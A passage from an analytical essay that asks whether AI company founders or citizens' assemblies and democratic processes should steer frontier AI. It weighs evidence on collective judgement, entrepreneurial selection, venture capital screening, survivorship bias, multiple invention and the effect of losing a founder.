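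Winner's most famous example is weaker. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, made the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people away from the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the rules already kept buses off those parkways.

Winner also thought that people have the most choice when a technology is new, and less as money, equipment and habits build up around it. At the start they can decide whether to have the technology at all, but later they can mostly decide only the details of its design. Those details still matter. For instance, adding electronic sorters to the harvester changed who gained from it.

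If people should have a say in the rules they live under, and some technologies constrain them as rules do, then they should also have a say in those technologies, however good a founder's judgement is. The argument doesn't apply to products that people can easily avoid.

But a vote might not have protected the farmworkers. The harvester saved roughly a third of a cent per pound of tomatoes, and far more Californians ate tomatoes than picked them. Taking part in the decision would have given the pickers a hearing and perhaps some compensation, but it might not have led to a different machine.

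### An assembly to set the pace of AI

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in AI, and within hours Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The race continued anyway. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, explain why with a parable from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after it.

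Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of five AI companies, racing is worth 3, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A company should slow down only if it sees more than a 30% chance that all four rivals will too. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 74% sure that each one will slow down.

The companies therefore need reassurance more than punishment. Amodei and Altman have promised outside evaluators close access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang doubt that these evaluators can reassure a rival or a foreign government when the companies bring them in and set the risk limits they apply. They propose a citizens' assembly as a credible witness, one that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually picked by lottery to resemble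 the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and vote.

This works only if the race is a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 20, a company would race even if it were certain the others would slow down, and a trustworthy witness would only tell it that it could win. Landemore and Tang think a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Companies that don't believe this would need rules with penalties.

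Landemore's essay from the previous month, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, sets out a plan for wider participation. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, and produce a draft "constitution" within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

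Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result could not be enforced in court, but governments and companies that ignored it would lose reputation and perhaps access to joint research or chips. Landemore admits that many countries violate the Declaration daily, that the companies would control the models that summarise everyone's views, and that the values in such models are often more extreme than the public's.

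Other proposals would give citizens firmer powers. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly could be added to OpenAI's appointed board or replace its members. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes an American council of 100 people who would train for three months, serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI from a pool of candidates.

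The makeup of a citizens' assembly matters a great deal. In a global assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population, about 40 would be Americans and about 170 Chinese. It is hard to imagine the US government letting that assembly decide how fast American companies develop technology, or the Chinese government accepting an assembly with those numbers reversed.

Anderson Cooper's question about who elected the decision-makers also applies to citizens chosen by lottery. Defenders of lotteries reply that everyone had the same chance of being picked, which is not true of founders. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that everyone else would still have to defer to a few people they can't vote out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on such temporary groups and argues for more attention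 to lasting publics and how AI may change them.

### Do many people judge better than a few?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a crowd of mediocre judges can beat an excellent one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and an odd number *n* of voters each pick the right one with probability *p*, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right is

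P = the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every *k* above *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters who are each right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 it is right about 99.9% of the time, which no founder can match.

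But if each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong. Independence matters just as much. Suppose a misleading story reaches everyone one time in five, and each voter's chance of being right is 30% when it does and 61.25% when it doesn't. Each voter is still right 55% of the time on average, but a majority vote among millions is right only about 80% of the time. With more than two options, majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a problem that Kenneth Arrow generalised.

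Lu Hong and Scott Page made a different claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They simulated people searching for the highest number on a circle of 2,000 random numbers. Each searcher has three step sizes, such as 2, 7 and 11, and moves whenever one of them leads to a higher number. When she gets stuck, the next member of her group takes over. Ten randomly chosen searchers beat the ten who had done best alone by about two points out of 100. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Landemore relied on this work in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to argue for rule by the many.

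Hong and Page also offered a mathematical proof. Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that their theorem was false as stated and almost trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that wherever the group gets stuck, somebody in the population can find an improvement. A large enough random group will include all of those people, so it always finds the best solution. The proof compares this group with a "best" group made up of copies of the single best searcher, who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson thought the proof gave no support to claims about real groups of people.

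The simulation is more interesting than the theorem, but its result also depends on its assumptions. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the experts often win when the numbers on the circle vary more smoothly, because skill on one problem then carries over to the next. Skill at designing chips probably carries over like this, but nobody yet knows whether skill at running an AI company carries over to judging how AI will affect society.

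Condorcet, Hong and Page all assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer. But the right pace for AI depends partly on how much danger people will accept in return for faster cures, and founders have no special expertise on that. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) is roughly right to give assemblies questions about values and acceptable risk, but not the diagnosis of urgent technical failures.

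### The case against

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy. He also argues that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, create its own moral blind spots, and fail to remedy the injustices that motivate the demand. He would prefer to make existing government agencies and officials more democratic.

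His point about duplication is strong where a regulator exists. America's Food and Drug Administration already reviews AI that reads medical scans, so a citizens' panel on each product would add little. The point is weaker for the most powerful general models, because Congress has left their safety testing to the companies. Assemblies also demand a lot of time. One with 1,000 members that met for 14 days would take up 14,000 person-days, and people with inflexible jobs would find it hardest to attend. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common arguments against democratizing AI seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions.

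Voters' lack of information is a better objection to referendums than to assemblies. The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that a sensible voter may stay ignorant because studying an issue takes hours and one vote among millions almost never changes the result. A member of an assembly of 150 has much more influence and has time to learn. But as she learns, her views become less like those of the people she is supposed to represent.

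A majority may also stop something that only a minority needs. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the scientists developing in vitro fertilisation, who continued with private money. The first baby was born in 1978, and millions more have been born since. If either the public or the state had been able to forbid the work, infertile couples would have borne the loss.

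In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about a similar danger in AI. He criticises a kind of democracy that looks for the majority's true values and then pushes minorities to go along with them, which a single constitution for every chatbot could do.

In vitro fertilisation was a private choice, though, and couples who disapproved of it didn't have to use it. Majority approval makes more sense for technologies that nobody can avoid, provided that the majority can't override some rights.

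### What earlier assemblies achieved

One of the earliest citizens' panels on a technology may also be the most influential. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT and had a board of local residents study the risks. In early 1977 the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council wrote this recommendation into law. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the pause evidently did no lasting harm. The board had influence because the council could act on its advice and had promised nothing to the universities.

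France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a more ambitious mandate but a worse result. Its 150 members met over seven weekends and made 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for government by lottery, says that more than 60% of them are now policy, but in 2021 the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals. They had asked, for instance, for a pause on 5G mobile networks until someone had assessed the effects. Macron rejected the idea in front of technology entrepreneurs and joked about people who preferred the "Amish model".

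Assemblies on AI have mostly had to rely on goodwill. A 2025 assembly's report, posted on the website of the Swiss technical university EPFL, presents 20 proposals from 40 participants "in the hope that they will be well received".

Landemore also lists exercises run by companies. In 2022, Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of collecting public input, and Anthropic trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans. In some areas, that model was less biased than the standard one. But in January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written with help from Claude and a few outside experts. The public had no power to insist on a role, even though its principles had improved the earlier model.

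### What people tell pollsters

Americans want more control over AI. Kornbluh cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter federal regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll that Austin reports, 86% would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That question at least included a drawback, though few people would oppose something called "independent safety standards".

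Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Some people apparently want the pause but not the regulation, although probably only the government could impose a pause. Inconsistent answers like these are a reason to let people discuss a question before they vote on it.

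These questions are about what should happen rather than who should decide. Pew came closer to asking who should decide in August 2024, when it asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the government to regulate it effectively. About 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, and 62% had little or none in the government. So neither founders nor the officials who want to replace them can claim the public's trust.

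### Executives who ask for democratic control

On 25 November 2026 Amodei wrote that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. He was responding to an Axios report that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Amodei called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but was more open to letting it complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. Amodei accepted that society might need to limit how freely AI builds its successors, and to slow some uses while people adapt to losing jobs. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, noted that Altman had said much the same about keeping humans in control.

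The journalist Garrison Lovely answered that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) compares Amodei's statements about timing. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are slow. In September he favoured some joint oversight by elected governments, which he said would take years. He has also written that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If AI arrives that soon and oversight takes years, the oversight will come after the most important decisions.

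Lovely is also sure that no public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour, but this is only a guess. More than a billion people use AI chatbots. Using a product is not consent to everything its maker does, but such wide use suggests that many people would not vote for a ban.

Meanwhile, the companies are still making the decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and will fund the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the American securities industry's self-regulator, but Austin points out that a government commission oversees that regulator and nothing similar would oversee the new body.

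Amodei has a partial defence. If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would continue, and there is no global assembly he could hand the decision to. But he doesn't need one to share control of Claude's constitution. In 2025 Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week, so it can reach the public. Landemore asks him to open the next revision to the people who live with its consequences. That would give citizens a say in how Claude behaves, but not in whether Anthropic should build its successor.

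## Does self-selection pick people with good judgement?

Founders make decisions like whether to build the next Claude, so a lot depends on their judgement, but nobody tests it before they start. Pelikan thought markets find able founders by elimination. He couldn't test this directly, but other economists have studied each stage of the process separately. Some people decide to start a company, investors fund a few of them, and a few of those companies survive. Good judgement may help at each stage, but so may luck and other things.

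### Who decides to start a company

People who start companies are very optimistic about them. When Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 American business owners, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% put the chance for a business like theirs that high.

Most people also rate themselves above average at things like driving. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo used a game to test whether such overconfidence leads people into markets where they lose money. Each player in a group decided, without talking to the others, whether to enter a market with room for only a few. The best-ranked entrants shared $50, and every entrant who ranked too low lost $10. With room for four, nine entrants would break even as a group and eleven would lose $20 between them. The ranking was random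 in some rounds and in others depended on how well the players would do in a quiz or puzzle afterwards.

More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The difference was largest in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that skill at trivia would affect their earnings. These players knew they were good at trivia, but they didn't allow enough for the others having volunteered for the same reason. Many expected the average entrant to lose money and entered anyway. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect". A programmer who is better than 95% of her colleagues may make the same mistake if she starts an AI company, because most of her rivals will have been better than 95% of their colleagues too.

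People don't always enter too often, though. In similar experiments, Moore and Cain (2007) found that people overrate themselves against others on easy tasks and underrate themselves on hard ones, because they know how they did but have to guess how others did. If founders behave the same way, too many will start restaurants and photo apps and too few will attempt fusion reactors. Karp and Zamiska made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley, but they blamed its culture.

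Entrants can also be too optimistic on average even when people in general are not. Suppose a café would lose $10,000 whoever ran it. Ten people estimate its profit, and their estimates are right on average but range from a loss of $50,000 to a gain of $30,000. Only the two or three who expect a gain will want to open the café, and all of them are wrong. The decision to enter therefore selects people partly for their mistakes. Those mistakes may still be useful to others, as in Bernardo and Welch's model, where overconfident people act on their own information instead of copying others, and so reveal that information to the group.

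### Clever teenagers who broke the rules

Founders do have some traits that should help them. *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) used a survey that followed thousands of Americans from their teens or early twenties into middle age. Many self-employed people are carpenters or truck drivers who work alone, so the paper looked separately at people who had incorporated their businesses. Incorporation costs money, but it limits what the owner can lose, which matters most to someone planning a large and risky investment.

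As teenagers, the future owners of incorporated businesses had scored higher than others on aptitude tests, thought better of themselves and felt more in control of their lives. They had also broken more rules. The survey asked about 20 kinds of misbehaviour and trouble with the police, including shoplifting, fighting and selling drugs. The future owners were twice as likely as people who became employees to say they had taken something by force. Teenagers who combined high test scores with rule-breaking were especially likely to start an incorporated business later, and their earnings tended to rise most when they did.

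Owners of incorporated businesses were already doing well before they started them. Levine and Rubinstein analysed earnings among white men working full time and found that future incorporated owners had earned about $28,000 a year more as employees than others with similar education and experience. When they became owners, their annual earnings rose on average by a further 29% of a typical employee's pay, partly because they worked longer hours. So self-selection into this kind of business picks people whom employers already valued. But the median incorporated business had two employees, and few of these owners decided the direction of any technology.

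Moving from roughly the 10th to the 90th percentile of family income also raised the odds of owning an incorporated business by more than 55%, even after Levine and Rubinstein controlled for the person's own traits. They estimated that the same move in test scores raised the odds by about 64% before controlling for family background. Harju, Juuti and Matikka (2025) found no such link with parents' income in Finland, although people there with high incomes of their own were more likely to start incorporated companies and ran more successful ones. The effect of family money may therefore depend on the country.

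In *Transformative and Subsistence Entrepreneurs*, Akcigit, Alp and colleagues (2025) used Danish records to compare founders with researchers. They divided people into ten equal groups by IQ test score. People in the top group were 20 times as likely as those in the bottom group to work in an occupation that produces patents, but only a little over half as likely to start a company with employees. The best predictor of starting a company was having a parent who had run a business.

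The pattern changes for companies that try to innovate. About 17% of the firms hired at least one research worker, and Akcigit and colleagues called their founders "transformative". They used hiring instead of growth to include ambitious founders who failed. Among founders in the bottom IQ group, 4% were transformative, compared with 33% in the top group. Even though clever people start companies less often, someone in the top group was between four and five times as likely as someone in the bottom group to found a company that did research. Founders of technology companies are therefore cleverer than average, but intelligence is much more strongly linked to working as a researcher than to founding a company and directing the research of others.

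An IQ test also leaves out experience, which seems to matter a great deal. Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, matched American tax and census records for 2.7 million founders. The average founder was 42 when the company started, and the founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies were 45 on average. Founders who had already worked in the same industry also tended to be more successful. These findings suggest that the famous founders who started at 19 or 20, such as Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, are a poor guide to who succeeds. They don't prove that experience improves judgement, since a 45-year-old with a good salary may give it up only for an unusually good idea.

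### Is starting a company a bad bet?

If most founders would have been better off in a job, we might doubt their judgement about their own lives, let alone other people's. Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, found that people who had been in business for ten years had median earnings 35% below what they could have expected as employees. They did not seem less able than employees, so he concluded that most were giving up income for benefits such as being their own boss.

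Hamilton studied self-employed people in general. Hall and Woodward (2010) studied founders of companies backed by venture capital in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*. They found that the average founder made millions of dollars when her company was sold or went public, but that almost three-quarters of founders got nothing at that point. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that a fairly cautious person with less than $700,000 in savings would have been better off in an ordinary job. They concluded that start-ups attract people who mind risk less, already have more money, like running a company, or are optimistic about their products. Of these traits, only optimism has much to do with judgement, and it may be a sign of poor judgement.

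Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025), in *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, have since repeated the exercise with data on 248,454 founders, and the results look worse. About 88% got nothing when their company was sold, went public or failed, while the top 1% received 79% of all the money. Even when a company was sold successfully, any one founder had a 39% chance of having left earlier and received nothing.

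An average payoff of $5.6 million can justify a high chance of failure for a founder who doesn't mind risk. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that someone who cared only about the average would give up as much as $350,000 a year in salary for the chance to be a founder, while someone who moderately disliked risk would give up only about $28,000. Two people with equally good judgement could therefore make opposite choices when facing the same odds. Founders' poor typical payoffs show that they tolerate risk or overrate their chances, but we can't tell which from the payoffs alone.

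*Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (Manso, 2016) argues that earlier researchers underestimated the rewards of entrepreneurship because they overlooked the value of being able to try a business and quit. Suppose a job pays $70,000 a year. A business has a 20% chance of earning its owner $150,000 a year and an 80% chance of earning her $40,000, and she will learn which after one year. If she had to stay in business for ten years, her expected total earnings would be $620,000, less than the $700,000 from the job. If she can return to the job after a bad first year, they rise to $836,000. A survey of first-year owners would find median earnings of only $40,000, which would make starting a business look like a mistake even though it offered higher expected earnings than the job.

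People seem to quit their ventures quickly. According to the magazine Entrepreneur, Manso found that 52% of ventures lasted less than two years, and that people who went back to a job had lifetime earnings similar to those of people who never left. This suggests that trying was a reasonable risk for them.

Manso's argument does less to explain Hamilton's main result, which concerned people still in business after ten years. In the example above, everyone who stayed that long would be earning $150,000. Some of the owners Hamilton studied may have preferred independence to money, and others may have underreported their earnings in the survey. *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* (Bhandari, Kass and colleagues, 2026) used American tax records instead of surveys and found that self-employed people had considerably higher average incomes than similar employees, and that their incomes grew faster.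 The paper found little sign that people were giving up money to be their own boss.

Both results can be right, because Hamilton reported a median and Bhandari and colleagues an average. If nine owners earn $40,000 each and a tenth earns $1 million, the median is $40,000 but the average is $136,000. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self employment*, Bhandari and colleagues chose to follow the typical dollar of self-employment income rather than the typical self-employed person. Their results are therefore more informative about people who run successful businesses, and Hamilton's about everyone who stays self-employed.

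### What investors can tell in advance

Investors assess founders before funding them and have a strong reason to judge well. In 1999 two venture capital firms each put $12.5 million into Google, and one of them had made about 320 times its money by 2005. But other investors turned Google down. David Cowan, a partner at Bessemer Ventures, reportedly asked a friend how to leave her house without going near the garage where Google's founders were working. Fred Wilson, of Union Square Ventures, met the founders of Airbnb in 2009 and thought highly of them, but couldn't imagine air mattresses on living room floors competing with hotels.

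Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) tell these stories in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, but they also offer better evidence. A large and successful venture capital firm gave them the scores its partners had given each start-up when they first invested. The scores had a correlation of 0.1 with eventual returns, so they accounted for about 1% of the variation. Companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as companies that failed.

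This evidence comes from one firm, but the correlation was even lower in a sample of angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. The evidence also covers only companies that got money. Height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball player will score the most points, but short people rarely become professionals. Similarly, investors may be good at rejecting hopeless founders but unable to rank the ones they accept.

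Investors can make money without ranking start-ups. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Funding it would lose $10 on average. But suppose 10% of such projects pass a test, and those that pass have a 10% chance of success. An investor who funds only the projects that pass can expect to make $890 on each, so it is worth paying up to $89 to test a project. In practice, the test is usually a small first investment. About 55% of American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned.

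So venture capital works more by stopping failures early than by recognising good founders. That is close to what Pelikan described, except that in the early years a few investors eliminate the failures, before customers have had much chance to judge the product. Which founders get funded also depends on whom they know and how many partners in a fund have to agree to a deal.

The method also favours some technologies over others. A test is useful only if it is cheap and quick, as tests of software usually are. A new way of making fuel or electricity may need a full-sized plant before anyone knows whether it works. Venture investors put a lot of money into solar power and biofuels for a few years, did badly, and mostly left. In 2010, 51% of American venture capital went to information technology and 27% to the life sciences. Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda argue in *Venture Capital's Role in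 Financing Innovation* (2020) that venture capital suits only a narrow range of technologies, and that a few investors control much of the money.

AI fits this pattern better than its enormous cost would suggest, because a company can train a fairly small model, show it to investors and customers, and use the response to raise money for a larger one. Someone with equally good judgement and a better way of making cement would find it much harder to show early results. The founders whom investors have made powerful are therefore the able people from a few industries, and we shouldn't assume that able founders would do society the most good in those industries.

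### How much does success prove?

The last filter is survival, which impresses people most. We rarely hear from people who failed, so we can wrongly credit founders' success to qualities that those people had too. This error is called survivorship bias.

Suppose 1,000 bold founders and 1,000 cautious ones start companies. Of the bold founders, 2% end up with $100 million each and the rest with nothing. Of the cautious ones, 0.1% end up with $100 million each, 50% with $5 million, and the rest with nothing. Twenty of the 21 founders with $100 million are bold, and they will recommend boldness in their memoirs. But the bold founders make an average of $2 million each, and the cautious ones $2.6 million.

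A founder's second success is better evidence of good judgement than the first, because luck is less likely to explain both. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers, Kovner and colleagues studied founders who started more than one company with venture capital. Founders whose earlier company had gone public were clearly more likely to succeed again than first-time founders were to succeed, while those who had failed did only about as well as first-time founders.

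A calculation shows how much we can conclude from this kind of record. Suppose 10% of founders are good judges, who succeed 30% of the time, and the others succeed 10% of the time. A group of 1,000 founders each start a company, and those who succeed start another.

| Stage | Good judges | Others | Share who are good judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All founders | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one success | 30 | 90 | 25% |
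| After two successes | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Good judges are three times as likely to succeed as other founders, but they are so outnumbered that most founders with one success are not good judges. A founder with two successes has an even chance of being a good judge. Still, an investor who backs only founders with two successes will find good judges five times as often as one who picks at random.

A first failure, however, is only weak evidence of poor judgement. Of the 880 founders who fail the first time, 70 (about 8%) are good judges, compared with 10% at the start. In this example, a founder who has failed once has an 11.6% chance of succeeding next time, and a first-time founder has a 12% chance. Gompers and colleagues found a similarly small difference among real founders.

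The calculation assumes the two successes are independent, but a founder who has succeeded once finds it easier to raise money, hire people and win customers, whatever her judgement. Suppose this adds ten percentage points to everyone's chance the second time. Of the 30 good judges, 12 now succeed again, and so do 18 of the 90 others. Two successes then raise the chance that a founder is a good judge to only 40%. Gompers and colleagues thought part of the persistence they found came from this kind of advantage. They also found that part of it came from skill at choosing the right industry at the right time, which is a real but rather specific form of judgement.

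### From commercial judgement to judgement about society

Suppose a founder has succeeded three times and we are fairly sure it wasn't luck. She is probably good at working out what people will pay for, hiring the right staff, persuading investors and abandoning bad ideas. But the case for letting her direct technology for everyone also depends on her being good at judging what will benefit people who are not her customers.

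Some of a founder's ability probably carries over to directing technology. The founder of a battery company is likely to know better than most politicians how cheap batteries will be in five years, and the head of an AI company may see a dangerous ability in a new model before anyone outside the company knows about it. These are predictions about technology they work with every day.

A founder gets much less practice at predicting her product's effects on society than at predicting its sales. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that we should trust it only when the expert works in a fairly regular environment and has had a good chance to learn its patterns. A founder who changes a price can see the effect on sales within weeks. If her product makes teenagers lonelier, it may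 take ten years for anyone to notice, and by then researchers will be arguing about other possible causes, so she could make the same mistake throughout a successful career without finding out.

The studies of founders measure only commercial results, so they can't settle how closely the two kinds of judgement are correlated. Levine and Rubinstein looked at owners' earnings, Kerr and colleagues at investors' returns, and Gompers and colleagues at which companies went public. A founder who got rich while doing great harm to outsiders would count as a success in all three.

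Selection could work against good judgement about society. Suppose half of all founders turn down profitable projects that would hurt other people, and that this lowers their chance of success from 12% to 8%. These founders would make up 40% of those who succeed at their first venture and about 31% of those who also succeed at their second. Their share could rise instead if customers and employees prefer companies that behave well. The rule-breaking that Levine and Rubinstein found is similarly ambiguous, because it might lead a founder to challenge a pointless licensing rule or to ignore a safety rule that protects other people.

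Henry Ford saw that ordinary people would buy a simple, cheap car when many other manufacturers were building for the rich, and few founders have matched his success. In 1920 a newspaper he owned began publishing a long series of antisemitic articles, and Ford dealers helped to distribute the paper. By the late 1920s he was also losing the car market to General Motors. One man's record doesn't show what founders in general are like, but Ford's success in selling cars clearly didn't qualify him to advise the public on other subjects.

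Even a founder's good record of predicting such effects would be a reason to trust only her predictions. Altman's record may be a reason to take his forecasts of AI's harms seriously, after allowing for his financial interest in them, but it is no reason to give his opinion more weight than anyone else's on how much harm other people should accept.

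## Does it matter who the founders are?

Founders' judgement matters less if other people would have built the same things anyway. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. If Bell had not filed, people would still have had telephones. If all technology were like this, it would make little difference whether founders were wise or who had chosen them.

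### Would somebody else have invented it?

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. As *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, he pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made independently. Merton still thought geniuses were useful, because each did the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists.

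People often forget that Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called discoveries "virtually inevitable" only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Founders and investors have some influence over what people pay attention to.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers make the same discovery independently, which a list of coincidences can't show. In structural biology, where scientists deposit nearly every protein structure they work out in a shared database, more than one team had worked independently on about 2.9% of the proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate. For American patents, official disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02%.

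But Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) found a much higher rate among famous inventions. Potter examined about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that other people had worked on the same idea in 105 cases. In 72 cases, or 38% of the total, more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, for example, developed jet engines separately in Britain and Germany in the 1930s.

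Both results can be right, because important problems attract more people. Suppose one inventor gives up on an idea, and each year there is a 2% chance that somebody else will produce it. The chance that nobody produces it within 20 years is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If the idea is obviously valuable and the yearly chance is 10%, that figure falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main lines of technology would probably develop in much the same way without any particular inventor, but that many of the smaller offshoots would not.

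He worries most about ideas whose importance nobody recognises until later. Potter thinks this may not be much of a risk, because his list includes some inventions of that kind and still shows a high rate of duplication. But his list can include only things that somebody invented, so it leaves out any valuable idea that everyone missed. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that we would have most of today's important technologies without the people who became famous for them, but it can't show that we would have missed nothing else worth having.

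Better evidence on that comes from groups of scientists who lost contact with each other. Clancy describes research showing that during the First World War, the subjects of papers published on the two sides became less alike each year. During the Cold War, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov trained a school of students in Moscow, and American mathematicians did far less work in the areas his school developed. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on problems of that type. So the direction of research depends on who is doing it, and a single influential person can change it for decades.

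### What happens when a company loses its founder

Another approach is to see what changes when companies lose their founders. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide looked at companies whose founders died. Founders often leave when a company is already in trouble, so simply comparing companies that lost their founders with companies that kept them would be misleading.

Becker and Hvide studied 16,127 Norwegian firms that each had a majority owner at the start in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), an early version of their research. That owner died in 205 of the firms. Becker and Hvide matched each of these with a similar firm that had started in the same year and whose founder lived. The deaths reduced firms' survival by about 25% and doubled their risk of bankruptcy. After four or five years the firms showed no sign of catching up, though Becker and Hvide had expected them to recover after a dip.

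The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths, partly because it counts anyone who owned at least 10% of the firm at the start. Among the larger start-ups, sales fell by about 60% on average after the death. Losing any boss suddenly is disruptive, so Becker and Hvide also looked at the deaths of managers who had not founded their firms. These did less damage, which suggests that founders contribute something their successors can't easily replace.

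But most of these firms were small, and few resembled OpenAI. In *Founder CEOs and innovation*, Lee, Kim and Bae (2020) studied US-listed companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. When a professional manager replaced a founder, the company's patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, fell by 43.8%. Research spending doesn't explain the fall, since founders did not seem to spend more. But their companies produced more of both the very best and the very worst patents, and inventors tended to leave once the founder was gone. Few founders die suddenly while running public companies, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general pattern.

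*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Ewens and Marx studied 11,929 American companies backed by venture capital, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. On a simple comparison, the companies that replaced a founder performed worse. To test whether replacing founders was the cause, Ewens and Marx used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a rival. When a state makes these agreements harder to enforce, investors can hire outside executives more easily, and they replace more founders. Companies whose investors replaced a founder for this reason were more likely to go public or sell for a good price. The benefit seemed larger when the founder left the company altogether.

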